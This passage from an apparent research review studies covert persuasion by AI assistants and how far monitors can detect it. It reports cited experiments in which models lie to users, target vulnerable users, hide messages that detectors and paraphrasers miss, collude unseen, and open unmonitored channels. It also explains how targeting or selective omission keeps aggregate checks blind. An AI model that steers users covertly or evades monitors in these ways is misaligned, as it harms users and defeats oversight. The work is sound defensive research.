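A monitor could try to learn the permitted range from how existing assistants behave. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,536 responses to product queries from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries in Google Search. Among responses that recommended products, ChatGPT stated a first-person preference in 79%, Gemini in 7% and the search summaries in 2%. The products also often changed when the researchers repeated a request. A range wide enough to include all three services would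 rule out very little.

Copying existing behaviour to set the permitted range is also circular. Anwar and colleagues argue that to collect a reference set of innocent reasoning written by language models before they answer, an auditor must already be able to tell which reasoning is innocent. Similarly, a range based on assistants already on the market would include any slant they share.

### The right totals and the wrong customers

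Now suppose the monitor knows exactly what share of recommendations should be for kettle A, but not which kettle each customer needs. Of 10,000 customers, half need A and half need B, and 1,000 of them are high spenders. A compliant agent recommends the right kettle to everyone. A persuader wants high spenders to buy A, so it recommends A to all of them and to fewer of the other customers, which keeps the overall share at half.

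| Customers | Number | Compliant agent | Persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| High spenders who need A | 500 | A to all | A to all |
| High spenders who need B | 500 | B to all | A to all |
| Others who need A | 4,500 | A to all | A to 4,000, B to 500 |
| Others who need B | 4,500 | B to all | B to all |
| Total recommendations of A | | 5,000 | 5,000 |

If the customers arrive in random order, the two agents' lists of recommendations have the same distribution (a total variation distance of 0), so no test on those lists can tell the agents apart better than chance, even though 1,000 people have the wrong kettle.

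A record that shows each customer's need next to the recommendation raises the distance to 0.1 per customer. If compliant agents never make mistakes, one wrong recommendation proves that an agent is not compliant, and checking 29 random customers gives a 95% chance of finding one. But real agents make mistakes, so a 10% error rate could be carelessness. The monitor would then also want to know who spends a lot, because all the mistakes about high spenders favour A and all the others favour B. Knowing customers' spending but not their needs would not be enough, because high spenders might need A more often, which could also explain why A goes to 100% of them and 44% of everyone else.

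Language models already recommend different options to different customers without being asked to. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as personal assistants to 32 invented users. The users differed in five traits, including wealth, but had the same name, made the same requests and had the same 200 options to choose from. On average, the flights recommended to wealthy users cost $85 more than those recommended by an assistant that knew nothing about the user, and the flights recommended to poor users cost $51 less. An auditor who looked only at the average over both groups would have seen a rise of about $17, an eighth of the $136 gap between them.

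Matching the users exposed the gap, but it did not show that the assistants had steered anyone wrongly, because wealthy travellers may prefer a better seat, as Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence is clearer when users say what they want. When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended fares averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. Stating a maximum price, which is a very narrow permitted range, brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

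Another defence is to withhold the information an agent would need for targeting. When the researchers blocked access to financial details, the gap on flights mostly disappeared. Blocking other details did not help reliably, and hiding employment raised the gap on health insurance by 40% for one model. The agent could still work out who was wealthy from what remained.

An agent may also treat nearly everyone well and target only a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from background details and behaved appropriately with the rest. Training often barely changed scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. An auditor who read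 100 random conversations would expect to find only two with targeted users, and would have to know what made those users vulnerable to see the pattern.

### Persuasion without a false statement

The economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies how far one person can steer another by choosing what information reaches them. In one example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She acquits everyone if she has no evidence, and convicts 30% if an investigation reveals the whole truth.

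The prosecutor gets convictions in 60% of cases by choosing a less precise investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are not. The judge knows these rates, works out that each defendant it points to is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, and convicts all 60. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, no more than if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence. The prosecutor reports every result honestly, and the judge knows that he designed the investigation to get convictions.

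Bayes's rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, limits him only by requiring that the judge's belief in guilt, averaged over all defendants, equal the 30% she started with. Here she ends up 50% sure of guilt for 60% of defendants and certain of innocence for the other 40%, which averages to 30%. He cannot get more than 60% of defendants convicted, because if she were at least 50% sure of guilt for more than that, the average would exceed 30%.

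An assistant could do the same with one well-chosen question. Suppose an expensive kettle suits 30 customers in 100, and people buy it only if they think there is at least a 50% chance that it suits them. The assistant asks all 100 whether they ever boil a single cup. The 30 it suits all say yes, and so do 30 of the other 70. The assistant can then truthfully tell these 60 people that the kettle suits half of the customers who say yes, and all 60 buy it. The assistant never asks how often they boil a single cup, which would have separated the two groups.

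### When it pays to swap customers

The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but Lin and Liu's used-car buyers see only how many cars pass, and the dealer exploits this by swapping good cars for bad ones. Lin and Liu call a policy credible if the sender cannot profit from any change that leaves the frequency of each message the same.

Unlike the dealer, the prosecutor would gain nothing from a swap, because a conviction is worth the same to him whether or not the defendant is guilty. Lin and Liu prove more generally that every policy is credible if the sender's payoff does not depend on the facts of the case, or depends on them only through a separate term that the receiver's choice does not affect.

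The kettle persuader's commission works the same way. Suppose it earns £1 for each customer who buys A, whoever the customer is, and everyone follows its advice. In the example with 10,000 customers, it earns £5,000 whether or not it targets high spenders. If it instead earns £5 for each high spender and £1 for anyone else, it makes £7,000 from honest advice and £9,000 from the swap. A monitor who can read the commission agreement can therefore tell whether matching totals are reassuring. Under the flat rate, the persuader can earn more only by recommending A more often, which the monitor can detect by counting recommendations.

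With three or more products, the agent could also move customers in a ring, from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, without changing any of the totals. Lin and Liu show that a policy is credible exactly when no such ring is profitable, so ruling out swaps between pairs of customers is not always enough.

The consequences can be severe when the two sides' interests conflict. In their model of a used-car market, a seller who could commit to a disclosure policy would reveal every car's quality, because that would maximise her profit. If buyers can check only how often she sends each message, she cannot credibly tell them anything useful, because rational buyers expect her to swap messages between cars and so ignore her. Kettle customers who suspect nothing, however, would keep taking the advice.

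### How far a chatbot fits

These models differ mainly in what binds the sender. In all of them the receiver is rational and knows what the sender wants.

| Model | What binds the sender | What the receiver observes |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian persuasion | A design chosen in advance and honest reporting of the result | The design and the result |
| Credible persuasion | The frequency of each message | The message and the overall frequencies |
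| Cheap talk | Nothing | The message |

Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples where the commitment is realistic, such as clinical trials, which researchers must register before they enrol any patients. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that AI advisers fit the last row better, because they usually speak after seeing the relevant facts and cannot bind themselves to a policy that an outsider has verified. This seems right from the customer's side. A developer does fix a model's probabilities before the conversation starts, but in the theory this works as a commitment only if customers can see what the developer fixed. A monitor who counts recommendations is closer to the middle row.

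A rational customer who knows the assistant's bias is fairly safe even when its advice is cheap talk. Suppose the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and the assistant always wants the customer to spend 0.12 more than that. She would discount any precise figure, knowing that the assistant exaggerates. According to the calculations in *Truthful AI Advisors*, the assistant can credibly tell her only whether the right amount is above or below 0.26. She then spends 0.63 or 0.13, the midpoints of the two ranges. Her spending averages 0.5, the same as the right amount, so the bias makes the advice vague without raising her average spending. With a bias of only 0.01, the assistant could credibly distinguish seven ranges.

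Customers of a covertly persuasive assistant do not know it is biased. A customer who believes the assistant has no stake would take its figure at face value, and the assistant could raise almost every purchase by the full 0.12. Disclosing the assistant's goal therefore protects a careful customer even if its behaviour stays biased.

Another guarantee also does not cover customers who do not know the goal. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game with the same preferences and starting beliefs, so their result is an upper limit on what a sender with less commitment can gain. That limit applies only to receivers who understand the game they are in. The earlier limit based on total variation distance still holds for customers who do not.

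Lack of commitment may not restrain a sender much anyway. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) studies senders who can run experiments and hide the results, facing receivers who know this. Such a sender can still do as well as one with full commitment if at least one experiment is always available and the receiver has some response to silence that the sender likes no better than the outcomes of full commitment. For example, a judge might acquit when the prosecutor has nothing to report. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes a more direct approach with language models, in which the persuader describes the types of speaker it might be, honest or dishonest, so that the listener can weigh its words accordingly during the conversation.

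### What a fact-checker would have to know

The prosecutor's reports are all true, and so is the assistant's statement that the expensive kettle suits half of the people who answered yes. A fact-checker would have to know about a better investigation to object to the reports, or about a second question to object to the statement about the kettle.

Priyanshu and colleagues give an example in which the user asks for the most affordable flight to Chicago. An assistant with no personal data finds a $91 ticket. An assistant that has read the user's emails about finance recommends a $601 business-class seat. Across the experiments, assistants that recommended more expensive flights to wealthy users rarely mentioned that a cheaper one existed. Checking that the $601 fare is real would not reveal the problem, but anyone with the full list of flights would quickly find it.

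An assistant can steer users without making a factual claim. Williams and colleagues trained a booking assistant in a setting where its bookings failed and users gave bad ratings when it admitted the error. It often lied that the booking had worked, which a fact-checker with the system's logs could catch. It also learned to talk people out of travelling by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. That question contains no claim to check, so a monitor would have to know about the failed booking, which the assistant had left out, to see what was wrong. In another setting, the model advised users who were considering something harmful, such as trying smoking, and it learned to leave out the bad consequences.

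Economists have known since the early 1980s that when sellers may stay silent but may not lie, rational customers can sometimes get them to disclose information by assuming the worst about anything they leave out. If an assistant describes a kettle's speed, price and colour but not its noise, the customer concludes that the kettle is loud, which gives a seller with a quiet kettle good reason to mention it. This works only if the customer knows that kettles differ in noise and that the assistant has the figures.

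Asking for a fixed format does some of this work for her. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested four requests that users could add when talking to chatbots whose operators had gently steered them towards sponsored products. The most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero across two from OpenAI. A table puts the options side by side, so a missing option or price is easier to notice. But the table needs the right columns, since one with no column for noise would still hide the quiet kettle's advantage.

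Stricter fact-checking could also make omission more common. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models an audience that can pay to verify what it hears, and finds that cheaper verification makes the sender's best public message less informative. The result concerns political communication, but a covert persuader that expected every claim to be checked would have a similar reason to make fewer claims.

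In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. A shop could impose a similar duty by making the assistant record every fact it looked up and every option it rejected, which would let a monitor find omissions without already knowing about kettles. But as Kamenica and Gentzkow point out, a duty to disclose makes it even more important who decides what to investigate, because a prosecutor need not disclose the results of a test he never ran. Likewise, the assistant's log would not include the question of how often customers boil a single cup, because the assistant never asked it, so the monitor would have to think of it herself.

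## Experiments on hidden messages in language model text

Several groups have tested whether language models can hide messages just through what they choose to write. In most experiments, researchers either told the model to hide something or trained it to. There is much less evidence of models hiding messages without being told or trained to.

### Models under instructions to hide a message

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al., 2025) tested whether models could pass on encoded messages and conceal their reasoning. *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (Karpov et al., 2025) studied both prompted and trained models. Both papers mainly judged success by whether a receiver recovered the message.

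Tailor, Pan and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models in October 2026 (*Beyond End-to-End Recovery*). Each model wrote 2,400 texts. For each text, it received an everyday request, a secret phrase of up to 20 characters and one of six rules for hiding the phrase. It had to hide the phrase in an answer that would look normal to a monitor. A second copy of the same model, given the rule but not the phrase, then tried to recover the phrase. The researchers also wrote a program that used the rule and the phrase to check whether the text really contained the phrase.

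| Model | Second copy recovered the phrase | Program found it at first | Program found it after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89% | 43% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 53% | 49% | 50% |

The first column probably overstates how accurately the models communicate. When the researchers changed one character of the hidden phrase in 58 texts, Gemini returned the original phrase 44 times and the altered one 4 times. It seems to have corrected what looked like a spelling mistake, which it could not do for a password or a card number. When the researchers replaced the whole phrase, Gemini recovered the new one in 48 of 49 texts, so it was not just guessing from the topic.

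The results in the other two columns are a concern for monitors. Gemini often followed the rules in ways the instructions had not spelled out, and the program missed these cases until the researchers read the texts and extended it. Gemini then moved from last place to first on the same texts. A monitor usually knows neither the rule nor the phrase, so failing to find a message is weak evidence that there is none.

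A different model may also fail to detect the message. Gemini had written almost all of the 158 texts with one of these unexpected patterns, and it recovered the phrase from 157 of them. GPT-5.4 mini recovered it from 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from only one. When Tailor and colleagues told these two models where and how to look in 72 texts with various patterns, Claude's successes rose from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30.

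*Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) reports a very small set of trials in which a Claude Opus 4.6 agent with access to tools built working hidden channels when told to. Models without tools never fully agreed on an undetectable scheme unaided.

### Trained and unprompted senders

*Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) reports on five models trained to hide 32-bit secrets in their replies. They got 96.8% to 97.8% of the bits right, but only 37.5% to 61.5% of the secrets were fully correct, because a single wrong bit makes the whole secret wrong. Their average scores on ordinary benchmarks fell by 0.8% to 6.4%, so a drop in general ability would not have exposed them. Probes, small classifiers that classify a model from its internal activity instead of its text, detected all five.

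Text statistics may be less useful against a model trained to send hidden messages. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) proves that a model can carry large hidden messages while its relative entropy from the original model stays within the range that ordinary fine-tuning produces. If a developer regularly fine-tunes an assistant, a monitor has to tolerate shifts of that size, and a hidden message can fit within them.

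The evidence on unprompted behaviour comes mostly from groups of agents. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Mathew and colleagues in which simple hidden communication emerged unprompted because the training rewarded the wrong thing. It also cites a 2026 security incident in which sandboxed agents exploited a flaw in a package manager to open unmonitored channels to one another. In one test environment where agents colluded without instructions, they mentioned the coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. The other 227 did not necessarily contain hidden messages, since agents with the same goal can sometimes coordinate without communicating.

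### How well detectors do

Tailor and colleagues had a judge model rate how suspicious each text was from 0 to 10, showing it only the request and the reply. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a random text with a hidden message gets a higher score than a random innocent one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For two groups of Gemini texts written under the same rule, the AUROC was 0.98 and 0.72. In four other groups it was at least 0.93, though some of these groups were small. Much of the text probably read oddly enough to raise suspicion without the judge finding a message.

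A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss many hidden messages. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) tested a statistical detector in November 2026 on replies from two older open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The researchers' code inserted the messages, so the experiment did not test whether the models would hide messages on their own. Some messages were long, encoded at about one bit per token, while others were only one to four bits, encoded in a few wording changes. The detector received the request, the reply and statistics from two other language models. It had also been trained on labelled examples of the same hiding methods, which a real monitor might not have.

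The detector's AUROC was 0.99 for the long messages and 0.73 for the short ones. With the threshold set for about 1% false alarms, it caught 51 of 104 long messages and 1 of 104 short ones, and wrongly flagged 1 of 104 innocent replies. For the short messages, the false alarm and miss rates therefore summed to 100%, as they would for a detector that ignored the text.

Averaging the detector's scores over several replies from the same sender would make hidden messages easier to detect. With an AUROC of 0.72, averaging about 16 independent replies would reduce both the false positive and false negative rates to 5%. This assumes that scores for replies with and without messages follow bell curves of equal width, and that the sender hides a message in every reply. A sender who used the short messages only occasionally would be much harder to catch.

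Results like these also depend on which hiding methods the detector was built for. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, catalogue 60 countermeasures against 148 ways of hiding messages in text, and find that newer hiding methods increasingly come with security proofs. Where such a proof applies, no statistical test on the text will help detect the hidden message.

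### Coordination among agents

Monitors that read conversations between agents have similar difficulties. In one of Rose and colleagues' tests, agents playing blackjack helped each other count cards through signals in their public messages. Model judges, including strong Claude models, could not tell these games from honest ones unless they saw a few examples of the type of signal. When the examples came from a different task, committee discussions, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs.

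Sometimes the public text contains almost nothing to detect. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated 2,500 committee discussions, some of which included agents secretly instructed to push the group towards a particular option. In 57% of these attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote. A monitor given every member's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. Checking for votes for the colluders' option gave an AUROC of 0.99, but this can only be done after the vote, when it is too late to prevent anything, and it requires knowing which option they wanted.

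Agents' actions can reveal more than their messages. *Colosseum* (2026) measures how far each agent's actions depart from the group's stated objective and compares this with a model judge's reading of the messages. The two assessments often differ. Some agents talk about colluding but fail to do it, while others collude without any sign of it in their messages. Adding a private channel between otherwise harmless agents sometimes increased collusion.

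Agents that use tools leave further traces, such as the timing of their messages and the order of their tool calls. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* proposes a detector for a monitor who cannot see inside the agents because other organisations run them. The detector combines these traces with word statistics and a test of whether one agent's outputs predict the outcome across repeated runs. It also shuffles the agents' identities, because in an honest group it should not matter which agent produced which output. It sets its detection threshold using episodes known to be honest. The design is meant to force colluding agents to suppress all these signals at once to avoid detection. The paper's result tables contain placeholder numbers, so the detector's performance is still unknown.

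Reported scores are much higher for detectors that read the agents' internal activity. In *Beyond the Transcript* (2026), one such detector reached an AUROC of 0.993 on auctions between copies of the same model and 0.854 when the bidders were different models. A monitor outside the company that runs the agents would not normally have access to this internal activity.

### Rewriting every reply

An operator can also disrupt hidden messages without detecting them, by having a second model paraphrase each reply. Roger and Greenblatt found in 2023 that this substantially restricted hidden communication in their tests, but in Mathew and colleagues' experiments a year later, paraphrasing did not consistently prevent hidden messages.

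Dimgba and Williams tested paraphrasing together with their detector. They instructed Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, to reword the text and keep its meaning.

| Which replies the system rewrote | Long messages stopped, of 104 | Short messages stopped, of 104 | Innocent replies rewritten, of 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 104 | 103 | 104 |
| Those flagged at a sensitive setting | 104 | 72 | 35 |
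| Those flagged at about 1% false alarms | 51 | 1 | 1 |

Rewriting every reply reduced the capacity of both channels almost to zero. The receiver still extracted some bits from the rewritten long messages, but only 49.6% of them were correct, which is about chance. When the system rewrote only flagged replies, any hidden message the detector missed got through unchanged. The configuration that rewrote the fewest replies left nearly all innocent ones alone but gave almost no protection against short messages, which can do a lot of harm with only a few bits, as the pharmacy example showed.

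Dimgba and Williams also let a sender learn whether each message had arrived and switch methods if it had not. With the sensitive setting, 12 of 48 messages arrived complete after three rounds of feedback, compared with 6 for a sender who never adapted. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Adding randomness to the rewriting showed no clear benefit.

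Rewriting every reply may damage good ones. Dimgba and Williams checked for this only with automatic measures of similarity and quality, not with human readers. A small rewriter could easily drop a qualification from medical advice, and a larger one would cost more to run.

### What rewriting leaves in place

Even a rewriter that works perfectly removes very little hidden influence. If the kettle persuader recommends A to 55% of customers, faithfully paraphrasing every reply leaves that share unchanged. If its replies mention that A boils faster but omit that B is quieter, the paraphrases will too. Rewriting may reduce small differences in warmth or emphasis, but the choice of facts and arguments remains because a faithful paraphrase has to preserve it.

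Replacing words with synonyms can break a code carried by word choice, but customers respond to the meaning, which stays the same. To remove the slant, the rewriter would have to add the missing fact about kettle B or change the recommendation. It would then be giving advice, so the monitor would need to check the rewriter too.

Codes hidden in the meaning of a reply survive paraphrasing and are hard to detect. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* identifies choosing which true statements to make as the hardest channel for its detector, because it leaves few traces in style or timing.

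### Traits that pass between models

A model can also pass a trait to another model through data that looks irrelevant, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 as subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for a particular animal, generates unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. A "student" model that started from the same weights picks up the trait when it trains on that data.

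In *Covert Influence Between Language Models*, Shah, Chooi and colleagues (2026) repeated this with Qwen 2.5 7B. They told the model to like a certain animal, asked it for random numbers, and kept only valid number sequences. They scored each sequence by how much more probable it was with the instruction than without it, then trained copies of the original model on different sets of 10,000 sequences. The highest-scoring sequences passed on the preference more strongly than a random selection did. They also worked for animals such as elephants and dogs, for which the transfer had previously seemed to fail. For most animals, the lowest-scoring sequences passed on almost none of the preference.

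That score is the weight of evidence from the kettle example, averaged over tokens. The sequences that carry the preference best are therefore those that give the strongest evidence that the biased teacher, rather than the unbiased one, wrote them. They look meaningless to a person, but a monitor that has the same model and correctly guesses the instruction could use the same score to detect them.

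In a second experiment, the teacher answered everyday requests in ordinary language instead of generating numbers, and a model judge filtered the answers three times to remove mentions of the animal. The preference then passed from the 7B model to a 3B Qwen model. It had not passed between these models through numbers, but Shah and colleagues treat that earlier result as inconclusive because other researchers have reported transfer between different models through irrelevant data.

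They also tested training in which the student writes its own text and learns to match the teacher's word probabilities. The teacher was told to answer in Hindi, but the researchers blocked every Hindi token from its probabilities, and an inspector reading the training data would have found only English. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained by one with 8 billion on the 50 most effective prompts, still answered 83% of new English questions in Hindi, compared with 44% when the prompts were random.

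Text can also influence a model without any training. Gemma 4 31B wrote 100 neutral instructions, and a judge discarded any that seemed to favour either option in a given choice. With the best of the remaining instructions, another copy of Gemma picked its less favoured option in 58% of runs, up from 3%. In all these experiments, the researchers selected the most effective material, which current models do not appear able to do unaided. Shah and colleagues therefore present their results as an upper bound on what a model could do deliberately.

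Subliminal learning may also be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) finds that it depends on LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on instead of all of a model's weights. The effect first grows and then shrinks as the add-on gets larger, and it disappears when training changes all the weights. The effect can also vanish if the system prompt used in training is missing later. Transfer is not always exact either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students often pick up related traits too. A sender could not rely on this channel, but a developer who trains one model on another's outputs could still pass on a trait by accident.

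### Whether shared weights act as a key

Numbers written by a teacher model affect a student that shares its starting weights but usually do little to one that does not, so the shared weights resemble a key. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that a bias in the teacher shifts the probabilities of its numbers in a way that depends on accidental details of its weights. On this account, training on those numbers can reproduce the bias only in a student with nearly the same details.

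A similar advantage appears without training. Shah and colleagues report that models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families could write instructions that steered copies of themselves, but not other models, towards an arbitrary codeword. The copies did not need to agree on a key beforehand.

Shared weights are also a poor key because the monitor may have them. Anyone can download an open model, and a developer has the weights of its own. The monitor could then train a copy on the suspect data and see whether its preferences change. Shared weights don't make the data statistically indistinguishable from ordinary data either, as a proper key can. The student learns the trait only because the teacher's probabilities have moved away from the baseline, so the limit on influence without a key still applies. The differences can add up to a large total variation distance over ten thousand sequences.

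Customers who read a list of numbers have no such weights, or anything else that would connect small irregularities in the list to elephants, and they do not learn by adjusting a copy of the model. Since the numbers did not influence even a smaller model from the same family, these experiments give no reason to expect them to influence people.

The results with ordinary language are closer to the kettle customers' situation. In the experiments without training, the influence usually came from framing, word choice and emphasis, which people respond to too. The judge had let these features through, but a careful reader could identify them afterwards. However, the receivers in these experiments were all language models, and the evidence about what human readers could notice is indirect because it comes from measurements of a model's internal activity.

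## Experiments on assistants with a hidden persuasive goal

In several recent experiments, researchers gave an assistant a persuasive goal, hid that goal from its users, and measured what the users then chose or believed. In one experiment the assistant changed nearly half of the decisions it targeted, while in the longest one it changed almost nobody's mind.

### Choosing a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a large catalogue of real Kindle titles. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, which most participants did not know. Sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest, so the baseline for picking one was about 20%, the rate expected if people chose at random.

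One group used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. Everyone else talked to a chatbot running one of five leading models and swiped through the books it recommended. For some, the chatbot simply showed sponsored books first, with their usual descriptions. For the rest, the researchers also told the model to persuade people to choose those books, and varied how openly it did so.

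| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

Changing the order of the books had little effect. The chatbot told to persuade sold sponsored books to 34 more people in every hundred than the chatbot that only changed the order, and the one told to hide its persuasion sold them to 14 more. The five models did not differ significantly when given the same instructions.

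The detection score combines the answers to two questions. After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering, and those who said no scored zero. The rest named the products they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those products that were sponsored. Someone who named two books, one of them sponsored, would score 50%.

The scores are low mainly because few participants noticed any steering. When the chatbot was free to persuade in any way, 22.3% of participants reported steering, and 80.1% of the products they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two rates gives 17.9%. When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% reported steering, and 68.0% of the products they named were sponsored.

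Some participants reported bias even when the chatbot did not try to persuade them. Among participants whose chatbot only changed the order, those who reported bias were right 37.6% of the time. The average score in that group was 3.6%, so about 10% of the group must have reported bias. These reports were not entirely wrong, because the order did favour sponsored books. But if we treat each participant as a monitor for whether the chatbot was persuading, they count as false alarms, at a rate of about 10%. The miss rate against the concealed version is about 85%. The two rates sum to 95%, only slightly better than the 100% expected from random guessing.

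Participants' choices contained more evidence than their reports did. If a monitor accused the chatbot whenever someone picked a sponsored book, her error rates would sum to about 86% against the concealed version. Against the unconcealed version, they would sum to about 66%, compared with 87% if she relied on participants' reports instead.

People can also know that an assistant has swayed them without recognising how. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes undisclosed advertising in chatbot replies and reports that many participants said the AI had influenced their decisions.

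Asking customers whether they were happy with their choice would not have exposed the steering either. Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. The chatbot users were more satisfied with the experience than the search users. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group whose chatbot had tried to persuade them. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which was not a significant change.

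Salvi and colleagues conclude that participants were really convinced, since most who had kept their book still kept it once they knew about the persuasion. Another possible explanation is that most participants were easy to steer because they did not care much which book they got. About two-thirds preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen.

### Steering people towards worse options

People who chose a sponsored book lost little, because it was as good as any other. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave AI advisers a more harmful goal. Each of 233 participants worked through three imaginary situations. Some made financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and the others made emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. They rated four options, talked to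 the adviser and rated the options again. One option was the best under the circumstances, and the other three were worse, such as a product that locks the buyer into a subscription or, in an emotional situation, blaming oneself.

A neutral adviser only tried to help. A steering adviser had a hidden instruction to promote one of the worse options. A third adviser had the same instruction and a set of established psychological tactics.

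A revised version of the study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports the journal's figures. The two steering advisers multiplied the odds of preferring the worse option by roughly five to eight. An eightfold increase in the odds would turn a 20% chance into 67%. The shift was up to 38 percentage points in the financial situations and up to 20 in the emotional ones.

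Most participants still called these advisers helpful. The suspicion figures in the next table come from the 2025 preprint and count people whose feedback mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

| | Neutral | Steering | Steering with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called helpful, financial | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Called helpful, emotional | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| Volunteered suspicion, financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
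| Volunteered suspicion, emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

Sabour and colleagues take the helpfulness ratings as a sign that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. The ratings are weak evidence, because someone can find an adviser both useful and biased. The comments participants volunteered are more direct evidence, but they probably understate how many people had doubts, because nobody asked them about it. Overall, about 15% of people with a steering adviser mentioned suspicion, compared with about 1% of those with a neutral one.

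The groups were also small. The 13.2% and 28.9% in the financial situations are 5 and 11 people out of 38, so the tactics may not really have made the adviser seem more suspicious. They also didn't make it detectably better at moving people to a harmful option.

Neither steering adviser was strictly a covert persuader, because some of their replies would fail a check. Some of the products they promoted did not exist, and the adviser with tactics used made-up information in about 4% of its financial replies. A fact-checker could have caught these problems, but would have had more trouble with that adviser's tactic of making people feel good, which Sabour and colleagues found in 30% of its financial replies and 46% of its emotional ones.

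*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could steer experts in their own field. The study gave 225 physicians anonymised cases from neurocritical care, their shared specialty. Each physician used the same model twice, once when it was instructed to steer them towards correct decisions and once when it was instructed to steer them towards harmful ones. The harmful instructions raised the share of harmful decisions from 2% to 49% and lowered the share of correct ones from 83% to 25%. More experienced physicians were not clearly more resistant.

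Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering. The physicians had only the advice and their own judgment of the case. A monitor could have done far better with the list of correct and harmful options that a panel of experts had agreed on in advance. Comparing the assistant's advice with that list would have revealed the pattern within a few cases.

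Replacing the human reader with an AI agent may reduce the damage but not eliminate it. In *The Illusion of Choice*, researchers corrupted the sources an assistant looked up and told the assistant to reframe what it found. Accuracy in a decision task fell by up to 50 percentage points for people who relied on the assistant and by up to 28 points for AI agents that decided on people's behalf.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

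Those experiments all measured decisions made during or soon after a conversation that the researchers arranged. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) followed 3,160 people who had access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

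Eight weeks with the covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The covert effect is hard to distinguish from zero. If the three groups were the same size, the difference between two group averages would have a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations, although adjusting for people's earlier views would make the estimate more precise. With or without that adjustment, the results rule out a covert effect close to that of the open conversation.

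We can't tell from a small change in attitudes whether users noticed the persuasion. They may have noticed the slant and discounted it, or they may have seen too little of it to be affected.

### Why the effects differ so much

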